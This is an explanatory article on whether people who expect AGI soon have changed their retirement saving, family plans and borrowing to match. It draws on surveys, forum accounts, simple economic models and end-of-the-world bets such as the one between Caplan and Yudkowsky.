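# What people who expect AGI soon have done with their money and careers

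## Short AGI timelines and the behaviour they would predict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some people expect it within a few years, which should affect ordinary decisions such as how much to pay into a pension, whether to start a six-year doctorate, and when to sell shares in an AI company. A number of these people have left a record of their decisions in public filings, share sales and their own accounts, so their actions can be compared with their forecasts.

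Transformative AI is a related term for AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The two terms overlap, but AGI could exist without yet being transformative, since employers might take years to reorganise around a system capable of most office work. A person has a short timeline if they think AGI or transformative AI will probably arrive within about ten years. The ten years are counted from the date of the prediction, because people in this field often change their minds.

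Most of the evidence concerns three groups. The first is the community around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. The second is employees of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, many of whom own shares in their employer. The third and smallest is the founders of AGI-thesis funds, investment funds whose published reason for their holdings is that AGI is coming soon. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible.

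The groups overlap a good deal. One person can read LessWrong, give to effective altruist charities and work at Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes how Anthropic grew out of the AI safety movement and the fear that AI could end humanity, though it is now losing allies in that movement. Similar behaviour in two of the groups is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were separate.

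### Three futures behind one date

What someone should do with their money depends on both when they expect AGI and what they think will happen afterwards. People who expect it at the same time can expect very different outcomes.

In the bleakest scenario, human extinction, unspent money is worthless, so it makes sense to spend sooner and put off repaying debts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical paper, suggests that if a whole market expected this, interest rates would be high, and the price of enjoyable things might jump as people competed to use up their wealth before they died or lost power. Some well-informed people hold views close to this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they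 can.

How much less a person should save depends on how likely they think extinction is. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, is about 2.2% a year. Someone who expects that risk would need their savings to earn a little over two percentage points more each year for saving to be as attractive as before. That would justify trimming pension contributions, but hardly cashing in the pension.

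A second possibility is abundance: AI makes everyone so rich that private savings hardly matter. The standard economic account of saving explains why this too favours spending now. A household saves until a dollar spent today is worth as much to it as that dollar plus interest spent next year. In the simplest version, where each extra percent of consumption always brings the same satisfaction, and leaving uncertainty aside, the condition is

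$$\frac{c_{t+1}}{c_t} = \beta(1+r)$$

where $c_t$ is consumption this year, $c_{t+1}$ consumption next year, $r$ the interest rate and $\beta$ a number just below one that stands for impatience. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, sets $\beta$ at 0.99 and growth at 1.8% a year before transformative AI and 30% after it. If consumption grows at 1.8%, the interest rate that satisfies the equation is about 2.8%. At 30% it is about 31%. Someone who expects growth of the faster kind to begin soon, and who can still borrow at 3% or so, should borrow and spend.

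If everybody expected AGI soon, interest rates would rise until borrowing was no longer tempting. But people with short timelines are a minority, and most lenders don't share their view. This also limits the sceptical paper's argument from calm markets. Low interest rates suggest that investors as a whole don't expect AGI soon, but a few thousand people could still expect it and act accordingly.

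In the third future wages collapse, because AI does the work, and the income goes to whoever owns the AI. Here saving is urgent. Maresca builds an economic model around this fear. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labour, and each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment:

$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int_0^1 (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj}$$

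In this formula $k_i$ is the household's capital, $K$ is the average, and the denominator makes the shares add up. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If it is zero, everyone gets the same amount. If it is one, a household 10% richer than its neighbour gets 10% more. That advantage grows to 21% when $\lambda$ is two and 46% when it is four. With $\lambda$ at one, households compete to be rich when AGI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, against about 3% without the competition. Higher values of $\lambda$ strengthen this effect, but by diminishing amounts. The competition leaves no household ahead of the others, because they all save more.

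The formula includes capital but not bonds, so someone who expects this future should want to own productive assets and might reasonably borrow to buy them. Cash in a savings account would do them little good.

Maresca assumes that wealth buys control of AI labour, whether through markets or politics, and doesn't try to explain how. The model also assumes that all households share the same beliefs about when AI will arrive, which real households don't. Its interest rates are therefore best read as an illustration. The model is more useful for showing where the disagreement lies. If a government gave everyone an equal claim on AI labour, $\lambda$ would be zero and households would have no reason to compete by saving more. A person's savings can therefore depend as much on the redistribution they expect as on when they expect AGI.

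The table sets out what each future would predict for someone who acted on it consistently.

| Future | Saving | Borrowing | Holding AI shares | Choosing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Less | More, to spend now, with repayment as late as possible | Only to sell in time to spend the gains | Try to prevent it, or enjoy the time left; avoid long training |
| Abundance | Less | More, to spend now and repay out of later wealth | Little need | Whatever seems worth doing now; avoid long training |
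| Falling wages, gains for owners | More | To buy assets, not to spend | More | Earn while wages last, preferably partly in shares; avoid long training |

A short timeline alone therefore doesn't predict any single behaviour. Someone who has emptied their pension and someone who has doubled their pension contributions may both expect AGI in 2030. Loans are also ambiguous, because any of the three futures could justify one, so it helps to know what the borrower bought. Whether someone starts long training looks like the clearest test of when they expect AGI, because a qualification that takes six years to earn loses much of its point if AGI arrives in four, whatever comes afterwards.

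Leverage is investing borrowed money on top of one's own, which multiplies gains and losses. An investor who doubles a stake with a loan loses 40% of their own money when the investment falls 20%. The lender may then make a margin call, a demand for more collateral, and an investor who can't meet it may have to sell at a loss even if the forecast later comes true.

Most people who think about this seriously hold a mixture of the three views. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and is a central figure in the LessWrong community, published his odds in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026. He sees a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else, such as a dictatorship or a war, permanently curtails human potential. That leaves a 56% chance of a better outcome. Someone with odds like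 these has reasons both to spend and to save, so an ordinary savings rate could be a considered response to the forecast.

### The dates people have given

Several recent forecasts can serve as benchmarks, provided each keeps its own definition attached.

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction). Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert's date for AGI is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

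Both dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, which the median respondent in each group considers 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts see a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, though combining medians this way is only approximate. The typical expert on the panel therefore doesn't have a short timeline. However, the institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, and agreement could lag behind the technology. The panel also answered in April and May, before a busy autumn.

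Alexander uses an easier test, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The resulting timeline is short but not extreme, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Alexander expects adoption to take longer, and gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. The date of adoption may matter more for household finances than the date AGI arrives, since someone who keeps their job for a decade after AGI will still have a salary to pay the rent.

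Other forecasters predict milestones that come earlier still. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the Automated Coder, which it defines as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. A company could reach that point while still needing its lawyers and accountants. Quoting a date for this milestone as a date for AGI therefore makes the forecaster's views seem more extreme than they are.

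Timelines among people who follow the field shortened sharply in November 2026. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalled in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* thinking earlier that year that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was "at least the better part of a decade" away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many others rethinking their dates that month, after the evaluation group METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

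Specialists still disagree about timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel notes that both regard this as a fairly small difference. For many practical purposes they are probably right, because even a 20% chance within about two years is high enough to affect people's plans substantially.

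For AI company employees, the best benchmark is a survey that Anthropic published in October 2026. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. That does not amount to a forecast of AGI, because AI could make such a discovery and still be unable to do ordinary work such as payroll. Patel recounts that AI has already solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours, which likewise doesn't show that it can do such work. The survey's question about respondents' own jobs is closer to a forecast of AGI. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they currently do at work, a view that only 5% of US workers held about their own jobs.

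The survey also suggests what future the staff expect. The Anthropic researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median employee's answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the median adult, according to Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report. Growth that fast resembles abundance, but Sacher and colleagues also found that employees who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, as did members of the public. Many of these employees may be imagining a much richer country in which their own skills are worth less, which is close to the future in which owning shares pays off.

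### Comparing belief with behaviour

A fair comparison starts with the forecast and conduct of the same person. Group averages can mislead, even about forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, a LessWrong post, points out that an average can move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. Matching one group's beliefs to another group's behaviour is riskier still. The 91% figure covers all the Anthropic staff who responded, so it doesn't show whether the employees who sold shares were among the 91%.

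The forecast and the decision being compared also have to come from about the same time. The forecasters whom the LessWrong post follows moved their AGI dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away during 2025. All those who revised between January and April 2026 moved them closer again. A decision Patel made in the spring of 2026 should be compared with the forecast that AGI was most of a decade away, and it would be unfair to call it inconsistent with an essay written that November.

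A person might have behaved the same way without expecting AGI soon. A 26-year-old may have no pension because they believe the world is ending, or simply because they are young. An AI company engineer may hold nearly all their wealth in the employer's shares by choice, or because they received the shares as pay and never sold them. A change in behaviour therefore usually deserves more weight than the behaviour at any one time. If the engineer's timeline shortens and their pension contributions stop a month later, the belief becomes a plausible cause, though a pay rise or a new baby could also explain it. The absence of a change is harder to interpret, because an employer who matches pension contributions offers an immediate return that even a fairly gloomy forecaster might not want to give up.

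People's investments can also influence their forecasts. Someone who has bought AI shares has a motive to believe that AI will be enormously valuable, and a fund manager has a motive to persuade others of it. A match between people's investments and their forecasts therefore doesn't establish which came first.

Much of the evidence is also fairly weak. Nearly all the evidence on private savings and debts comes from people describing their own finances in forum posts or interviews, and nobody checks their accounts. They may leave out awkward details, such as a partner's conventional pension. Filings and recorded transactions are more reliable, but they mostly cover funds and company shares, so the best-documented behaviour is that of a few wealthy people.

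Respondents in these samples tend to be self-selected. A forum thread about retirement draws people who are interested in the subject, and those who have done something unusual have more to write about. Even the Anthropic survey, which is large by the standards of this subject, has the problem to some degree. Park records that 1,334 employees answered an internal poll, and their answers weren't weighted to represent the whole staff. The 10,980 members of the public came from an online panel that people choose to join. The public could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers dropped those answers, and staff didn't have the option. These details can't explain away a gap of 52 percentage points, but they would matter for a gap of five. When the pollsters repeated the questions in September, the public's figure had risen from 39% to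 44%.

Press coverage adds another bias, because reporters are more likely to write about someone who cashed in a pension over AGI than about colleagues who left theirs alone. Without a count of those colleagues, it is impossible to say how common cashing in a pension is.

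## Retirement saving, spending and family plans

Retirement saving is a good place to look for the effects of expecting AGI soon, because savers give up the money for so long. Americans usually pay a penalty for withdrawing from a 401(k), the standard workplace retirement account, before age 59½. A 30-year-old who contributes in 2026 would usually have to wait until about 2055 to avoid the penalty, well after people with short timelines expect AGI.

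The best evidence would be a large survey that asked people both when they expect AGI and how much they save, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Surveys about timelines and surveys about saving

Volunteers run the LessWrong census most years as an online questionnaire for readers of the forum. They received 558 responses in 2023 and 279 in 2024. In both years they asked when the "singularity" would occur, a loose term for the point at which technological change, usually driven by AI, outruns human understanding. The median answer was 2040 in both years, based on 397 answers in 2023 and 201 in 2024. In 2023 they also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do, a question closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The median of 425 answers was 2030.

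So at least half of the people who answered that question had a short timeline. The median respondent was 29 and could expect the singularity about 14 years before being able to withdraw freely from a 401(k). If beliefs like these affect pensions at all, the effect should be visible in this group.

The survey's organisers didn't ask about pensions, savings or debts. Their questions about money covered annual income (a median of $65,000 in 2024, from 153 answers) and charitable giving (a median of $300, from 160). They also reported each question separately, so the published results don't show whether people who expected AGI soonest gave more away. Some respondents agreed to make their individual answers public, so anyone could check this, but with about 150 people answering the money questions, only a large difference would stand out.

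It remains unknown whether people with short timelines save less than others of the same age and income. Two other surveys of overlapping communities, the Effective Altruism Survey and the Astral Codex Ten reader survey, don't seem to have led to any published comparison of respondents' timelines with their savings. A pair of questions in the Astral Codex Ten survey could provide one with a large sample, since 5,982 people answered it in 2024, more than 20 times as many as took that year's LessWrong census. Average savings in these communities wouldn't answer the question, because about a quarter of the 2023 LessWrong respondents were students, who rarely have much of a pension whatever they believe.

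Economists have studied AI and saving among the wider public, but they asked about job loss rather than AGI. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses questions added to a national survey of about 1,300 US household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Among respondents with jobs, the share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%.

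Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less. The estimate adjusts for income, age and other circumstances, including any recent fall in their saving rate. This goes against the usual theory of precautionary saving, in which people who expect to lose income save more while they still can. Someone planning ahead for the falling-wages future would also be expected to save more.

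The most likely explanation is that many of these workers were already short of money. Among workers who said they could afford less than a year earlier, 35% expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could afford as much as before. Being able to afford less and worrying about AI also seemed to reinforce each other, since the effect for workers to whom both applied was nearly double the effect for those who could afford less but weren't worried about AI.

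The timing further weakens the link with AI. In 2024, workers who worried about losing a job to AI were about 15 points more likely than unworried workers to expect to save less. By 2025 the gap was only about five points, because unworried workers had become 10 points more likely to expect this while worried workers had barely changed. Yet worry about losing a job to AI had grown sharply in the meantime, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), a summary of the research. About 10% of respondents were worried in December 2025, at most about 130 people, so estimates for men, older workers and other subgroups are based on small numbers. All of these figures describe what workers expected to save, which may differ from what they actually saved.

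In January 2026, Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reported a much cruder poll, in which about 200 newsletter readers said whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. About 6%, or 12 people, said they would let AI handle the future, and roughly 94% said they would stick with their savings plans. The readers chose whether to reply, and they weren't asked when they expected AGI. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has good reason to stop saving without trusting it. The poll is a weak point of comparison, but it suggests that giving up on retirement saving has little appeal outside AI circles.

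The poll followed a remark by Elon Musk, who told podcast listeners that month not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". He predicted that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*), and he expected such abundance that everyone could have whatever they wanted. But HousingWire quotes him calling the retirement comment a "side recommendation", so it was advice to other people and doesn't show what he has done himself. Even a full record of his pension would be weak evidence, because he is the world's richest man and won't depend on one.

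### What people on the forums have changed

There is no proper survey, so the next best source is what people volunteer. In 2022 a LessWrong user who was thinking about transformative AI arriving in about 20 years asked others *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, and mentioned saving, relationships and health. About 20 people answered. Yanni, another member, later asked a similar question and wanted to hear mostly from people who had made noteworthy changes. The first example in the question was not saving for retirement. Seven people answered.

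Six more people mentioned their own pensions, spending or thoughts about children in discussions on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main website. The table counts all three groups. Some people are in more than one row, and many who answered on LessWrong are in none because they wrote about other things.

| What people reported | LessWrong, 2022 (about 20) | LessWrong, later thread (7) | EA Forum (6) |
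|---|---|---|---|
| Paying less into a pension | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissing, regretting or worrying less about retirement saving, with no change in payments reported | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Spending more | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Still saving for later life | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Doubtful about children, or putting them off | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Little or no change in how they live | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Of more than 30 people, one reported paying less into a pension. They had cut their 401(k) contributions because the money would be out of reach for almost four decades, but had put more into near-term investments, so they may not have been saving less overall. Another person in the 2022 thread saw no point in retirement planning because "we're all dead soon", and a third, in their twenties, worried less about it. Neither gave details of what they had done with their money.

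The clearest change in spending came from someone who had once been fanatical about retiring early and had accepted a much worse quality of life to save an extremely high share of their income. They now expected AGI in five to ten years, sooner than they had before, and were spending more. But they had also taken time off during the pandemic and found that not working didn't suit them, which would have undermined their plan to retire early regardless of AGI.

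Another person was planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand, and thought shorter timelines had influenced the decision a little. They were still saving towards early retirement, because giving up on a nest egg made them anxious. Shorter timelines also tipped them against wearing a mouth guard at night to protect their teeth from grinding, since the guard was uncomfortable and the damage lay years ahead. That choice may be a cleaner test of belief than a pension, because employer matching and tax relief give people other reasons to save for retirement.

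People who expect AGI soon don't always spend more. In the later thread, the person with the firmest date had assumed since 2015 that superintelligence would certainly arrive by 2030. They lived as cheaply as they could so that they would need less income while they worked on research ideas. Their monthly spending alone would probably have looked like that of someone saving hard for old age.

The respondents chose to answer, so these counts can't be used to estimate a rate for everyone with a short timeline. Changes are probably less common than the threads suggest, which makes it more striking that they include only one pension cut. But someone who wrote about their love life may also have stopped paying into a pension without mentioning it. Most of the answers date from 2022, long before many people who follow AI brought their AGI dates forward in the autumn of 2026.

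### Three accounts of a pension

Nate Soares is the best-known person to have given up on a pension. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, The Atlantic, August 2025) reported that he doesn't put money into a 401(k) because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Soares also said "we've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place.

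In this case, one person stated the belief, the behaviour and the reason at the same time, which is unusual in this subject. It's still a self-report, and the head of an organisation that predicts extinction would find it a little awkward to admit to having substantial retirement savings. The remark also doesn't say when the catastrophe is expected. Anyone in their thirties who expected one in 2045 could skip a 401(k) for the same reason, so the decision fits a 20-year timeline as well as a two-year one.

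An organiser of AI policy events recalled on the EA Forum in early 2024 that he had met an alignment researcher (someone who tries to make AI systems do what people intend) at a London party in summer 2022. The researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. He gave no date for AGI. The organiser spent weeks wondering whether to pay less into his own pension. He wondered again in June 2023 at an event he was hosting, where several guests put the chance of everyone being killed in about seven years at around 75%. He didn't report changing anything.

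If the employer was British, the minimum contribution is above zero. British employers must automatically enrol most staff in a pension, with total contributions, including the employer's share and tax relief, of at least 8% of a band of earnings. Staff who were sure they would never need the money could have opted out and taken the extra pay, but these colleagues apparently didn't. Their choice looks more like a hedge than a complete loss of faith in the future, and the employer's contribution would make that hedge cheap.

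Two readers replied that they were still paying into their pensions. One joked that people who work on preventing global catastrophes could think of a pension as a performance bonus. A third, probably in Australia, had come to regret every payment into their retirement fund that week, after Google announced its Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI its video generator Sora. They explained that their median date for AGI had changed less than their estimate of the chance that AGI would take a very long time. That chance matters most for a pension, because the money is most useful to someone who reaches old age in a world that AI hasn't transformed.

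Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, wrote in late 2024 that he could see AI seriously changing society within two to five years. He plans for this at work, since AI could make it easier to design a pathogen and could also speed up some parts of detection more than others. By his own account, he has mostly ignored the forecast in his private life. He saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, and says he is raising his children for the world of the recent past. He also chose extra solar panels over a heat pump by looking at historical returns and utility prices.

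Kaufman reported one small change. He was a bit more willing to put up with the problems in his wrists and other joints, in case medicine improved quickly. He also thought buying the solar panels might have been a mistake, because they tie up money he could have kept available. He thought markets were probably underestimating AI, but he hadn't worked out which companies would gain in ways their share prices didn't already reflect.

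### Does continued saving show disbelief?

Kaufman can believe his own forecasts and still plan for a future in which AI is no more important than the internet, because he thinks his private decisions matter most in that case. If AI becomes extremely capable, he expects the outcome to be either very good or very bad, and his savings would make little difference because he would be either rich or dead.

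The argument is partly right, but it leaves out what the saver gives up. Money put into a pension can't pay for a holiday this year, which the saver could enjoy whatever AI does later. Someone who thinks a pension will probably be useless should therefore put less into it, even if the pension matters only in an ordinary future.

David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global catastrophes, proposed a rule on the EA Forum that takes this cost into account. First estimate the probability that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time you plan to retire. Then save that fraction of what you would normally save. Someone who would normally save 15% of their income, and who sees a 40% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived, would save

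$$0.40 \times 15\% = 6\%$$

Multiplying a normal saving rate by the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by retirement rarely gives zero with real forecasts. Scott Alexander's June 2026 forecast implies a 25% chance that AI still can't do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2045. If AI that can do those jobs counts as transformative, someone who shares his forecast and plans to retire in 2045 would cut a 15% saving rate to 3.75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, whose answers imply roughly a 60% chance of no AGI by 2050, would cut the same rate to about 9% for a retirement starting then. Both could keep saving for retirement without contradicting their forecasts.

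Denkenberger's own early calculations suggested that people might want to save somewhat more than the rule gives. A simple model shows why. Suppose someone divides their income between their working years and retirement, and transformative AI makes retirement savings irrelevant unless, with probability $p$, it fails to arrive in time. If $s_0$ is the share they would save in a world without AI, the best share to save now, $s$, satisfies

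$$\frac{s}{1-s} = p^{1/\gamma}\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer, and so how much they dread being poor in old age. The earlier saving equation sets $\gamma$ to one. With $s_0$ at 15% and $p$ at 40%, it gives a best saving rate of 6.6%, close to Denkenberger's 6%. The best rate rises to 10% when $\gamma$ is two and 11.5% when it is three. Economists commonly use values in this range. A cautious person who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before they retire might therefore cut their saving by only a third or a quarter, to a rate that would still look ordinary.

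The rule gives the biggest cuts to the youngest savers, because transformative AI has the most time to arrive before they retire. They also have the smallest pensions and the most other reasons not to have one.

Denkenberger's rule assumes that savings are worthless once transformative AI arrives. But savings could matter more than ever if wages collapse and the owners of capital keep the gains, and he makes an exception for people who expect AI to take their job soon. In reply to Kaufman, one EA Forum reader suggested that a person's money and power at some crucial moment might decide whether they live for a million years and what that life is like. That would be a reason to care more about wealth now, but the reader admitted to not living this way, partly because they thought AI progress would probably stall before such breakthroughs.

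In an older LessWrong discussion, one member put about 7% of their income into retirement accounts, mostly to collect the subsidies. Someone in the discussion also argued that a saver with an employer match might withdraw the money early, pay the usual 10% penalty and still come out ahead. For example, if an employer adds $50 to a $100 contribution and the worker can keep the match straight away, withdrawing the full $150 incurs a $15 penalty and leaves $135 before income tax. The worker would have owed income tax on the original $100 anyway. Someone who expected AGI in three years could therefore reasonably contribute to get the match.

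Kaufman has argued that most people should keep using retirement accounts even with short timelines. His main example was the Roth 401(k), an American account that holds contributions made from taxed income and normally allows tax-free withdrawals after age 59½. He pointed out that the money is easier to withdraw early than people think, because some employers let workers move it to an account from which they can take out their own contributions at any time. Retirement accounts also offer some protection from creditors, and officials often ignore them when deciding who qualifies for means-tested help.

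A 41-year-old critic, who expected an explosion in AI capabilities well before turning 59½, thought this could cost people like them a lot. Gains in a Roth account are harder to withdraw early than contributions, and anyone who has bet successfully on AI will have an account that is mostly gains. By the critic's figures, an American in the top tax bracket who withdrew those gains early would lose 47% of them to income tax and the penalty. In an ordinary investment account the tax would be 23.8%, so each dollar of gains there would be worth about 44% more.

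Kaufman replied with an example at lower tax rates, in which a worker earns $100,000, invests it, sees it grow 2.6-fold, and makes an early withdrawal large enough to have $152,000 in hand. He calculated that $7,000 would be left in a Roth account and $19,000 in an ordinary one, which he considered a fairly small difference. However, he taxed the full amount sold from the ordinary account, although the tax applies only to the gain. Correcting this leaves about $30,000 in the ordinary account and increases the Roth's disadvantage from $12,000 to about $23,000. A traditional 401(k), which is taxed on withdrawal, does best in his example, with $46,000 left, but the worker has to start moving the money five years before they need it.

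The critic was still saving for retirement, so a count of people who had "stopped saving for retirement" would not have included them. But they preferred traditional accounts for new contributions because of when they expected AI to take off, and kept their existing Roth money as insurance in case progress collapsed. The type of account someone chooses might therefore reveal more about their timeline than whether they save.

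Some people also think the downside of being wrong is too large. An Anthropic employee, who had dropped everything in 2021 and moved across the Pacific to join the company, told Yanni that almost nothing on the list of life changes was worth the risk, apart from spending more time with family and friends. The employee thought saving for retirement wasn't that expensive, and recalled hearing that many researchers at RAND, the American defence think tank, stopped saving during part of the Cold War. If so, those researchers reached old age without that money, even though their forecast had been defensible.

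Continued saving would be stronger evidence that people don't believe their own AGI forecasts if none of these reasons applied. If someone gave a 90% chance of AGI within five years and expected money to be useless afterwards, that forecast would be hard to reconcile with paying far more than their employer will match into an account they can't cheaply withdraw from for 30 years. None of the savers in these discussions gave enough detail about their accounts and odds to show that they were in this position.

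### Children

Decisions about children are harder to interpret than decisions about pensions, because a short timeline can count for or against having children. Someone who fears extinction might not want to bring a child into the world, or might want one soon, while there is time. Kaufman suggested that it depends on what a person wants from parenthood. A short timeline makes it less appealing if much of what they want is to see a child grow up or to have grandchildren. He also suggested that a reason to wait could be that children conceived a few years later might benefit from embryo selection or gene editing. Denkenberger's rule doesn't work for this decision, because a couple can't scale down having a child.

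Forum posters differed on whether to have children. In the 2022 thread, a young doctor in India thought it more likely than not that AI would kill him by his forties, but still fully intended to marry and have children. He doubted that they would live past childhood, but thought a short life could be well worth living. Another person was reconsidering having children, and expected to put the time and money into children already in their circle. Two people on the EA Forum felt torn. In Yanni's thread, the person who was certain of superintelligence by 2030 didn't want children until the world's poor had access to life-extending medicine, a reason that had little to do with when superintelligence would arrive.

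People who were already parents seemed to change very little. One had young daughters who wanted to be an artist and a teacher. This parent often wondered whether those careers would make sense in 20 years, but mostly did nothing about it and encouraged the girls to pursue whatever they liked.

The LessWrong census has better numbers on children than on saving. In 2023, 85% of respondents had no children, though their median age was only 29. When asked whether they planned to have any, or any more, 34.5% said yes, 39% said no and 26.5% were uncertain. The 2024 figures were almost identical, at 33.5%, 39.3% and 27.2%. The median predicted date for the singularity was 2040 in both years, so the similar answers don't show how family plans would change if people expected it sooner. The organisers didn't ask for reasons, and the published results don't compare the family plans of people who expected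 the singularity in 2030 with those of people who expected it in 2060.

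## Loans and bets that pay only if the forecast is right

A borrower gets money now and gives it up later, the reverse of someone paying into a pension. Someone who expects money to lose its use before a debt falls due should want to borrow. Borrowing is also a more precise test of belief than saving, because the interest rate shows how confident the borrower has to be to come out ahead.

In a January 2023 EA Forum essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year, and who expects the same income as now if it survives. If this person borrows $10 at zero interest, they expect to repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be around to repay. They should be happy to borrow at any rate below 100%.

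The same reasoning works for longer loans. Suppose a borrower pays a real interest rate $r$ (the rate above inflation), repays everything after $T$ years, and would otherwise discount future money at a real rate $d$. On average they gain only if the chance of never having to repay is greater than

$$q^* = 1-\left(\frac{1+d}{1+r}\right)^{T}$$

If $d$ is 2%, a five-year personal loan at 9% above inflation makes sense only for someone who sees at least a 28% chance of extinction within five years. For a 30-year loan at 3% above inflation, a 25% chance within 30 years is enough. So a pessimist should look for long, low-interest loans. The rate should also be fixed, since interest rates would probably jump if other investors came to expect AGI too.

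An ordinary mortgage is only roughly a bet of this kind, because repayments start straight away. Someone who borrows $100,000 for 30 years at 6% will have paid about $29,000 after four years and will still owe about $95,000. Most people who buy a home have a mortgage, so having one is weak evidence that someone expects AGI soon. Remortgaging to release cash, or keeping a student loan that one could easily pay off, would be stronger evidence.

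### Who has borrowed

First-hand accounts of people borrowing, betting or running down their savings because they expect AGI by a certain date are very hard to find. The only two clearly documented borrowers are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Greg Colbourn. Both borrowed from people who disagreed with them, through end-of-the-world bets, in which the optimist pays the pessimist immediately and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world still exists.

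Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, had written publicly about a similar bet, against 30-year government bonds. Selling a bond short resembles taking out a long fixed-rate loan, since the seller receives cash now and owes the bond's payments later. But the broker normally holds the cash as collateral, so the seller can't spend it. The trade pays if interest rates rise while the seller is still alive, so it is a bet that other investors will change their minds.

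Other people have only discussed borrowing. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists with short timelines could borrow to fund AI safety work. A commenter on one of Colbourn's bets described how someone with $20,000 in shares could sell them, buy back $20,000 worth with half the money borrowed, and have $10,000 left to spend. Colbourn replied that a 50% fall in the market would bring a margin call, and that he hadn't really heard of anyone doing this.

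The economist Bryan Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks doomers obviously would borrow this way if they took their own view seriously.

### The terms of the bets

Caplan announced the first bet in January 2017, after paying $100 to Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the best-known people warning that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the full terms. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky could owe the money even if he is right about when AGI arrives.

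Doubling in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan describes his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. At a discount rate of 2%, the $200 due in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017, so Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance that he never has to repay is above 35%.

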